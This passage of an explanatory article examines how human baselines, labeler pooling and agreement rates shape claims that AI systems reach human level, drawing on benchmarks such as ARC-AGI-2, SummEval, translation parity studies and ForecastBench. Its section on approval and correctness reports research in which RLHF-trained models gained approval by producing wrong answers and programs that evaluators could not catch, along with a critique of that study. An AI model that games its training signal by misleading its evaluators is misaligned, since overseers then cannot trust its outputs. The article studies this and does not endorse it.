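The reweighted result did not rule out a bias toward one condition either. With 21 images per condition, the test could not detect a bias smaller than about 0.45 points, so Xu and colleagues ran another. Two people scored images for 40 new prompts under four of the conditions, so that conditions could be compared on the same prompt. The grader scored the correct description 0.38 points higher than the generator's own reasoning, while the people put the difference at 0.03. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the claim that the description worked better. Although the grader had matched the majority better than any two people matched each other, it was wrong by the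 standard of human judgment about a comparison the paper needed.

### How the pooling rule changes "human performance"

The human baseline depends on pooling as much as the reference answer does. Suppose again that five labelers are each right on 80% of the 100 replies, with independent mistakes. Someone who knows the correct answers could report any of these figures as human performance:

| Rule | Human score |
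|---|---|
| Average person | 80% |
| Best person, chosen after scoring | about 85% |
| Majority of the five | 94% |
| At least two people were right | 99.3% |
| At least one person was right | 99.97% |

The labelers are equally good by assumption, so the best person's extra five points are luck. The last two rules describe what people can do if someone else picks the right answers for them. They can show that a task is possible, but no person or panel performs at that level without already knowing the solution.

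Declerck and colleagues give figures for SuperGLUE's human scores, some of which are averages and others majority votes. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, researchers averaged the scores of individuals and got 80%. For RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they took the majority answer of five people and got 93.6%. By the formula above, the majority of five people who are each right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time. The pooling rule alone could therefore produce the whole gap, though it probably doesn't, because people often make the same mistakes and a majority vote then helps less. Still, the two figures give no reason to think that people find RTE much easier.

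The rule for pooling human judgments can also determine whether a system outperforms humans. Among the leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list, the best WiC score was 77.7%, which is only slightly below the human average but might have been far below the score of a human majority vote.

The two versions of SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension based on Wikipedia, also measured human performance differently. Version 1.1 scored one person's answer against the other people's answers, while version 2.0 used a majority vote over about five answers per question as the human prediction. By 2023, the best systems outscored the human baseline by 8.3 percentage points on version 1.1 and by 4.1 on version 2.0. The stronger human baseline may explain part of the difference, but version 2.0 also added unanswerable questions, so the two effects cannot be separated.

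Most of these human scores came from a small part of each test, while the systems were scored on all of it. People answered 300 of WiC's 1,400 items and 500 of RTE's 3,000. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 items, or 3% of the test, and scored 89%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The best system listed scored 92.4%, little more than one standard error higher. Pay for the people tested ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading test to $23.75 on the tests that SuperGLUE's creators ran themselves. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the human scores, but no one repeated the tests at higher pay.

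### The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation's leaderboard listed a "human panel" score of 100%. That score comes from the way the foundation selected the puzzles, and it does not show that each person solved every puzzle.

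*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's technical report, describes how the puzzles were selected. In a conference room, 407 members of the public tried candidate puzzles on computers. A candidate advanced only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. After further checks, each puzzle in the final benchmark had been tried by two to ten people and solved by at least two of them. The 100% human score therefore follows from how the puzzles were selected.

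Even without that selection, the rule would give a high figure. If nine people try a puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it, the probability that at least two succeed is 1 − 10/2⁹ = 98%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which lowers the figure, but a panel of people who each solve half the puzzles could still score close to 100%.

Several averages exist for the same group of testers:

| Human figure | What it measures |
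|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate averaged by puzzle |
| 66% | Successful attempts as a share of all attempts at the selected puzzles |
| 62% | The same share with rejected candidates included |
| 53% or lower | Outside estimate for the puzzles on which the leaderboard scores models |

Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, reported that ARC Prize gave a human average of 60% at launch. The lowest figure in the table comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It divides the average number of people who solved each leaderboard puzzle (about 4.8, according to a chart in the technical report) by the nine or ten who usually tried it. The post attributes the higher figure of 75% to the large public training set, which contains easier puzzles.

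These averages probably understate what the testers could have done. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt. They paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each correct puzzle, so testers had a financial reason to skip the hard ones. But dropping the candidate puzzles that almost nobody solved raised the averages.

Models have since passed all of these averages. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, according to the LessWrong post, about level with the lowest estimate for people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the foundation's 2026 competition exceeded 85% on a private set of puzzles, and that the best reached 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competing system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard while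 running offline on four graphics processors for twelve hours. The choice of puzzle set should matter little, because ARC Prize calibrated its evaluation sets to give scores within about a point of each other.

The winning system is therefore far above the average tester and almost nine points below the "human panel". How it compares with the best tester is unknown, because each person tried only about 33 puzzle grids on average. For the earlier ARC-AGI-1, the listed human score of 98% comes from one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The newer benchmark's 100% is the panel's score, so the two human scores measure different things even though they are almost the same.

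ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that scores how efficiently a player acts. ARC Prize used to take the second-best player as the human standard for each level and now takes the median player, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Together with a higher cap on the score for each level, this change raised overall scores by about half a percentage point, so a new pooling rule doesn't always have a large effect. ARC Prize still calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two of about ten people beat each game. This shows that people can beat the games, but the median is a better guide to how people play them.

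### When people differ for good reason

The argument for pooling depends on disagreement being noise around a correct answer. Researchers who study human label variation, the differences among labels that careful people give the same item, dispute that assumption. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which the linguist Barbara Plank names three sources of variation: disagreement among labelers, subjective questions that people see from different perspectives, and items whose wording allows several plausible answers. They argue that researchers should evaluate systems against different groups of labelers instead of a single correct answer.

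Suppose that a chatbot's joke about a religious minority strikes 60% of users as harmless and 40% as harmful, and that the 40% includes most members of that minority. A majority of five randomly chosen labelers would mark the joke safe 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so about 98% of the time. Pooling corrected mistakes earlier by the same arithmetic, but here it removes a real difference of opinion, and a larger panel removes it more thoroughly. A grader that marks every such joke safe would agree with the 101-labeler panel about 98% of the time, and the company would learn nothing from that score about the 40% of users who find the jokes harmful.

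*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which the instructions allow more than one reasonable interpretation, so that even a single labeler may find several answers acceptable. If the form permits only one answer, the labeler has to pick one, and the pooled judgment records that choice as if it were the only correct answer.

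Scoring graders by how often they match pooled forced-choice labels can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose that for 40 of 100 chatbot replies, every labeler finds both "safe" and "harmful" defensible but picks "safe" when forced to choose. The other 60 replies have clear answers. One grader gets all 60 clear replies right and calls the 40 unclear ones harmful. It matches the panel on 60% of the replies, although no labeler would call any of its answers wrong. Another grader gets 10 of the clear replies wrong and calls the unclear ones safe. It matches the panel on 90%. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking labelers to mark every answer they find reasonable. With those labels, the first grader would have no errors and the second would have ten.

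When each person gives only one forced choice, the labels can't show whether an item has more than one reasonable answer or is just hard. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people judge each of about 30,000 possible next turns in a conversation. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI grader using a five-point scale had an agreement of 0.34 with the most common answer where only two people chose it, 0.38 where three or four did, and 0.63 where all five did. Reporting results on only the unanimous items would therefore make the grader look much better than reporting results on all of them.

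Subasic and colleagues interpret disagreement among people as a measure of an item's difficulty. The pattern is also consistent with many of these items having more than one good answer, in which case the grader's score is low partly because the scoring allows only one. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations. Labelers who were careless or guessing would often change their answers, while those with a settled view would mostly repeat them.

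Whether to pool also depends on what the labels are for. Declerck and colleagues describe a distinction between prescriptive labeling, in which labelers apply one standard set by guidelines, and descriptive labeling, which records what different people think. If the chatbot company has written a rule against giving medicine doses, a labeler who overlooks a dose has made a mistake, and a majority vote is a sensible way to correct it. If the company wants to know whether its users find a joke harmful, the 60 to 40 split is the answer, and a grader should have to predict it.

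## Which people are compared, and under what conditions

Testing different people, giving the same people less time, or combining their answers differently can change the human score, and with it whether a model counts as human-level.

### One grader and two panels

SummEval, the summary benchmark that Calderon and colleagues used in their test, includes ratings from two separate panels, one of three experts and one of five crowd workers. It contains 100 news articles, each summarized by 16 systems. Both panels rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

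Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an AI grader rate the same summaries and compared its ratings with each panel's average. The grader was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and the three experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
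| Grader and the five crowd workers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| One expert and the other two | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.595 |
| One crowd worker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |
| Experts' average and crowd's average | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |

Averaged over the four qualities, the grader's correlation is 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers, so a researcher could call it fair or useless depending on which group's ratings they had. When judged against the expert ratings, the grader falls far short of an expert on consistency but does about as well as one on relevance, though it has the slight advantage of being compared with three people instead of two.

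The grader's limited ability does not explain its poor match with the crowd. When Narayanan tested six sizes of the same model, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' ratings predict the crowd's no better than the largest grader's do.

### Reliability and validity

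The Spearman–Brown formula measures only how consistent ratings are. Ratings also have to be valid, meaning they measure what the researcher wants to know. The crowd's average ratings have a reliability of about 0.83 on every quality, and the experts' range from 0.71 to 0.96, so both panels look reliable. A model's correlation with the crowd's ratings can reach at most about 0.91, so noise cannot explain a correlation of 0.04.

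Narayanan proposes a check that can reveal the problem. Researchers use SummEval to find out which systems write better summaries, so useful ratings should differ between systems. The statistic η² (eta squared) is the share of the variance in the ratings that a grouping explains:

η² = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (x_i − m)².

Here x_i is the rating of summary i, m is the average of all ratings, and m_g is the average in group g, which has n_g summaries. Chance alone produces a value of about (groups − 1) / (summaries − 1), which is 15/1,599 = 0.009 for the 16 systems and 99/1,599 = 0.062 for the 100 articles.

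| Share of variance explained | By system | By article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Grader | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's ratings vary with the article but not detectably with the system that summarized it. The chatbot company could have the same problem when it compares two versions of its chatbot on the same questions. If labelers marked every reply about suicide as harmful, they would agree with each other very well, but the company couldn't use their labels to tell which version is safer.

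Passing the check does not prove validity, because labelers who preferred longer summaries would also give different ratings to different systems. The check also assumes the purpose is to compare systems.

The finding comes from SummEval, the only one of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined that had what the full analysis needs. Researchers use all 13 to validate AI graders. SummEval's experts rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores the second time, while its crowd workers rated once and alone. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 among the crowd workers. The experts therefore agreed less than the crowd workers at first, and seeing each other's scores probably accounts for much of their later agreement. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap between the panels and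 warns against concluding that crowd workers do poor work. SummEval's were screened native English speakers who earned an average of $12 an hour.

A data error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowd workers would still agree with each other and their ratings would still vary by article, but all differences between systems would disappear. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement statistics, but this mix-up would not change those statistics. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but it is strange that five people who agree so well would see no difference between 16 systems. Collecting new crowd ratings for a few hundred summaries would help settle the question.

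### The same questions under four viewing conditions

For *HumanVQA*, researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested people on the same questions under different conditions. They took 960 questions about images, 96 from each of ten benchmarks, and reduced each to two possible answers so that guessing would score 50%. Of the 153 participants, 100 answered online, 20 answered in a laboratory, and 33 answered a subset of the questions with the original answer options.

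Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. A meaningless pattern followed each image to stop people from relying on an afterimage. These are the results for the online participants:

| Image shown | Question shown | Accuracy | Kappa between one person and the majority of the others |
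|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Without a time limit | After the image | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Without a time limit | Before and after | 81.0% | 0.63 |

The researchers gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen scored higher than the people who glimpsed the image and read the question afterwards, but only six scored higher than the people who read the question first and took their time. The other seven of those thirteen are above or below human level depending on the viewing condition. On the RealWorldQA benchmark, the conditions changed human accuracy by 24 percentage points.

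Human accuracy after only a glimpse of the image is an unfair baseline for a model that receives the whole image, and few researchers would choose it. But benchmark designers could easily differ on whether to show people the question before the image. With unlimited viewing time, that choice alone changed people's accuracy by 5.2 points.

The last column matters for the labeler reading because rushed labelers agree less with each other. Their agreement with a grader usually falls by less, since the grader isn't rushed. A company that rushes its labelers can therefore make its grader look closer to human-level without improving it.

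People can score higher than even 81.0%. The participants could not enlarge the images, and some questions concern small details in large photographs. On V*, a benchmark of such questions, people scored 60.6% in the best condition, while the published human score is 98.95%. The comparison is rough because the published score covers all the questions in their original format, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 38-point gap. On Winoground, which tests matching captions to images, the participants' score and the published human score are only two points apart.

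The display also helps explain why the best models outscored people. *HumanVQA* lists the questions that strong models answered correctly and most people got wrong. Three benchmarks, including V*, supplied 76% of these but only 30% of all questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model, scored 93.5%, which is better than people who can't zoom in, but it is unknown how it compares with people who can.

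Restoring the original two to five answer options on 192 questions lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26 points. Because these drops were similar, the answer format matters most when a paper takes its human score from one version of a test and its model score from another.

Most benchmark reports omit the details readers would need to make allowances for any of this. *HumanVQA*, an audit of 101 reports, also found 28 that included a human evaluation without giving the number of participants. Only one gave the screen resolution. *HumanVQA* points out that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody can reconstruct their conditions from the reports.

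### Human parity in translation

A human-level claim about machine translation involves two groups of people, the translators and the judges who compare their work with the machine's. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" with professional translators on Chinese news. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and parity meant that the scores for the human and machine translations did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

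Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, recruited professional translators to judge the same translations. Four saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the two translations and chose the one in better English. Both groups judged isolated sentences and whole articles, and could call a tie.

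| Question | Text shown | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentences | 86 | 103 | 0.24 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| English | Sentences | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| English | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

When professionals judged the meaning of single sentences, they, like the crowd workers, had no clear preference between the human and machine translations. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation. Its share of the non-tied votes on meaning rose from 46% to 58%, an increase with a standard error of about 5 points if the votes are independent. Judges who saw whole articles could notice errors that no single sentence reveals. In one article about an app, for example, the human translator always wrote "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used three different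 names for the app.

The study was small, and the judges often disagreed, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. The human lead in English on single sentences also shows that the results depended on what people had to judge as well as on context.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) provided much more data in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took translations from the 2020 competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and had them judged in three further ways. Crowd workers and professional translators each scored passages on the same scale from 0 to 6. Other professionals marked every error, with most major errors counting 5 points and most minor ones 1. All the raters could see the whole document. The table gives each translation's rank among the ten in its group (nine for the WMT ranking from Chinese).

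| Translation | WMT raters | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English to German, best machine by errors | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese to English, human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
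| Chinese to English, best machine by errors | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The two middle columns give the clearest evidence that the choice of people matters, because both groups used the same scale. Only the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd ranked the paraphrase, which linguists wrote by rewording an existing translation as much as possible, below two of the machine translations. Professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowd gave one, but the extra noise from fewer ratings would not explain this difference in ranking. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easier to check.

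Better judges can still score AI systems above humans. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, repeated the exercise on English–Russian translations from WMT 2024, using seven leading systems and one human translation. Their 13 professional translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated passage, against the original raters' 34 seconds, and found about seven times as many errors. They scored two systems above the human translation for accuracy (83.7 and 82.4 out of 100, against 80.8) but none for fluency, where the human translation led 87.1 to 84.1. Whether those two systems passed human level therefore depends on how much weight accuracy gets relative to fluency.

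Popov and colleagues also had less specialized in-house raters follow almost the same procedure as the WMT raters. They spent 2.5 minutes per passage and found five times as many errors as the WMT raters. Most of the improvement therefore came without professional translators or a new procedure, although the data don't show how much was due to extra time and how much to better selection of raters.

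Some researchers now claim only "layman human parity" for widely spoken languages, which at least specifies who the machines are compared with. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that most leading systems struggle to translate. One is an English sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-meter world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses, while the human translator did not. Because contributors chose inputs on which machines fail, the collection can't show how often machines do worse than people on ordinary text. It does show that machines can match people on average and still make errors that a person would easily avoid.

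### Choosing a reference population

Many human baselines use whoever was available. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 models that represent the meaning of text as numbers. People came fourth with 77.6%, just ahead of a model with 77.5%. The participants were men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology, with two for each English task and one for each task in another language. Such a small group can reveal badly designed tasks, which was one of the study's aims, but a different participant could easily have changed the ranking.

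The scales of Romero and colleagues refer to the whole world's population instead. If p is the share of people who would answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A system's results could then show how rare its performance is among people, in the same units for every test.

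Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate p. The model receives the question, the success rate of a group that took the test, and descriptions of that group and the world's population. It then predicts the success rate for the world's population. The data come from five sources, including international school tests and a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR.

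To validate the method, the researchers gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's rate was used unadjusted. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models seem to have made that prediction worse. Neither comparison tests the most important step, which is extrapolating from the people who took a test to the rest of the world.

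Another difficulty is that the base varies between scales. Romero and colleagues took an existing set of scales, on which a language model assigns levels from written descriptions, and estimated the base that fits each ability. The base was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, which is roughly how much material a task involves. At level 3, one person in 125 would succeed for knowledge and one in about 33,000 for volume. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so the assigned levels barely predicted how many people would succeed. Until researchers correct the scales, the same level on two of them does not represent the same difficulty.

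The scale has two weaknesses for questions about experts. First, small errors in the estimated success rate change the level most when few people succeed. On a base of 10, if 1% of people can answer a question and the model estimates 4%, the level drops from 2 to 1.4. Second, the scale measures how rare success is without identifying who succeeds, so finding out whether a system matches surgeons still requires testing surgeons. If 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people can answer a question, it is at level 5 whether those people are the leading surgeons or the residents of one town who know its bus routes.

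*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, would directly test its representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school. It would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. This avoids relying on a language model's estimates and shows the spread of human ability, which a single average hides. The sample excludes adults with less schooling, so "human" covers fewer people here than on the world scale.

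A general sample contains few specialists in any particular field. If one adult in 500 is a specialist, a sample of 1,000 will include two on average and has a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none. If the specialists are the best 0.2% at the task, a system could outperform 99% of the sample and still be worse than every specialist. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. They also say that tests of general abilities cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

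The chatbot company could use a representative sample to learn how the public reacts to a joke. To test whether a grader can spot the wrong dose of a medicine, it would need pharmacists or doctors with the time and reference works they normally have, since most adults don't know the right dose.

Experts also differ in how strictly they judge. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, six professionals marked errors in translations from Chinese, each covering roughly equal amounts of text from every system. The most lenient gave an average of 3.5 error points per passage and the strictest gave 6.3, a larger difference than between the best human translation (3.4) and the best machine translation (5.0). A machine that had to stay below a fixed error score could therefore pass with one professional and fail with another. The ranking is more trustworthy because each professional judged all ten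 translations of the same documents, so differences in strictness affected human and machine translations alike.

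## Matching outcomes

Scoring people and systems on results instead of opinions is one way to avoid disagreement between labelers. Some results are still close to opinion, such as whether people like a system's output as much as the alternative. Others depend on whether the output is correct when someone checks it. The effects of the output once people use it are the furthest from opinion.

### Output that people like as much

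Training chatbots on labelers' picks is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI grader could make the picks instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

The grader was a large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the model in training was a much smaller version. One copy of the small model learned from the grader's picks and another from human picks. The baseline was the same small model before either kind of training. People then compared the outputs.

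| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, people marked each reply as harmless or harmful. They called 64% of the baseline's replies harmless, 76% of those from the model trained on human feedback, and 88% of those from the model trained on AI feedback. The difference between 76% and 88% is statistically significant, but a model that refused every request would score close to 100%, so readers also need a measure of how useful the same replies are.

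In the first two versions of the paper, both from 2023, Lee and colleagues concluded that their method can reach "human-level performance". In the third, from 2024, they wrote instead that its performance is "on-par with using human feedback". The new wording is much better, because the experiment compares two sources of training labels. No person did the task that the trained models did, except that the people who wrote the Reddit posts in the summary data also summarized them. Labelers preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those 79% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 80% of the time. If "human-level" meant writing summaries as well as people do, both models far exceeded that level, and reaching it would not show whether AI feedback can replace human feedback.

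The third version's claim still needs a margin. Lee and colleagues call the two models equally preferred because 50% and 52% do not differ significantly from an even split. As with the agreement rates on MT-Bench, the lack of a significant difference doesn't by itself limit how much worse one model could be.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often the grader's picks matched human picks. For summaries, they used only pairs where the labeler had been confident, meaning a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. This follows earlier practice and removes noisy labels, but it also removes the close pairs, where graders and people disagree most, as on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues trained on all the pairs the grader labeled, and its agreement with people on those is likely to be lower than on the confident pairs alone.

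### Approval and correctness

The labelers in these comparisons chose the output they preferred. A summary can win even if it misreports the post, as long as it reads well and the labeler doesn't notice the mistake. If both models make such mistakes equally often, the head-to-head result is 50% whether the mistakes are rare or common.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. For each task, evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and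 after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, signal built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

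Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, about half of the answers were wrong. If people approve 23.5 percentage points more of those, overall approval should rise by about 12 points, which is enough to explain the whole increase. In the second, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than guessing.

The training signal that Wen and colleagues used for programs is especially relevant to the labeler reading. They had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This signal had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have called the signal nearly human-level and preferred it to actual correctness.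 After training on it, the model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five of an evaluator's own tests, and its wrong programs were harder to read.

"Correct" means something different in each task. A program counts as correct if it passes a full set of tests, about 34 per problem on average. The correct answers about the passages come from three to five people who had no time limit. The reading task therefore compares this panel with individuals who had three minutes, far too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces).

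A later reanalysis casts doubt on how the reading result came about. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that during training the model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from them. The reward model received no passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

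Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the other reading setting or the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

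Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point fairly describes many labeling jobs, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, and their own evaluators had the passage.

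Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either. Their model was wrong on 28% of questions after training, and nobody knows whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. But the original percentages are no longer good estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. One can still draw the narrower conclusion that training can raise approval without raising correctness if whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. The five labelers who all approved the wrong dose of a medicine couldn't check it.

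### Forecasts against people, crowds and events

Forecasting has a clearer measure of success, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. A researcher can ask individuals, crowds and AI systems to forecast the same event, then score them all without relying on anyone's opinion.

The usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave and y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the score for one question is

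B = (p − y)²,

and a forecaster's result is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score also makes the effect of pooling exact. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with an average of 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts, and this holds in general:

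average individual score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

A crowd's average forecast therefore never scores worse than its typical member's forecast, and it scores better whenever the members disagree. Matching an individual forecaster is a different achievement from matching a crowd's combined forecast, even when the outcome shows who was right.

The main ongoing comparison is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its human standard is a pooled judgment, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, the questions are either "market" questions, taken from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Metaculus, or "dataset" questions, which software generates from databases of, for example, share prices or armed conflicts.

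Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress at the recent rate. It extrapolated that models would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July, the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

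The evidence for parity is weaker than the evidence for rapid progress. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scores, lists the institute's p-values for a difference between superforecasters and the leading AI entries, none of which is significant: 0.41 for a system called Cassi, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The institute reads the overlapping intervals as more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. That is reasonable, but a non-inferiority test with a stated margin would show how far behind an entry could still be.

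The human score also dates from 2024, and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions as the newest models. To compare them, the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. In the simplest version of such an adjustment, a forecaster who scores 0.10 where the typical entrant scores 0.15 does better than one who scores 0.08 where the typical entrant scores 0.10. The method is sensible, but it needs other entrants to connect the old questions with the new ones, and errors in those links affect the comparison.

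Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, has pressed this objection hardest. *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The company's survey of superforecasters, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, adds two more objections. The first is that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where fast access to data may matter more than judgment. The second is that with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human mark by luck. For example, if 20 entries are all slightly worse than the superforecasters but each has a 10% chance of finishing ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%, assuming their luck is independent.

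In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

The same post gives Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and describes the AI's error as 50% larger. Good Judgment's 50% figure is correct for squared error. The square roots of the scores, which are closer to a typical distance between forecast and outcome, are 0.20 and 0.24, so on that scale the AI's error is about 23% larger. The gap looks smaller still on the leaderboard's own index, which runs from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score, and superforecasters score about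 80% to the AI's 76%.

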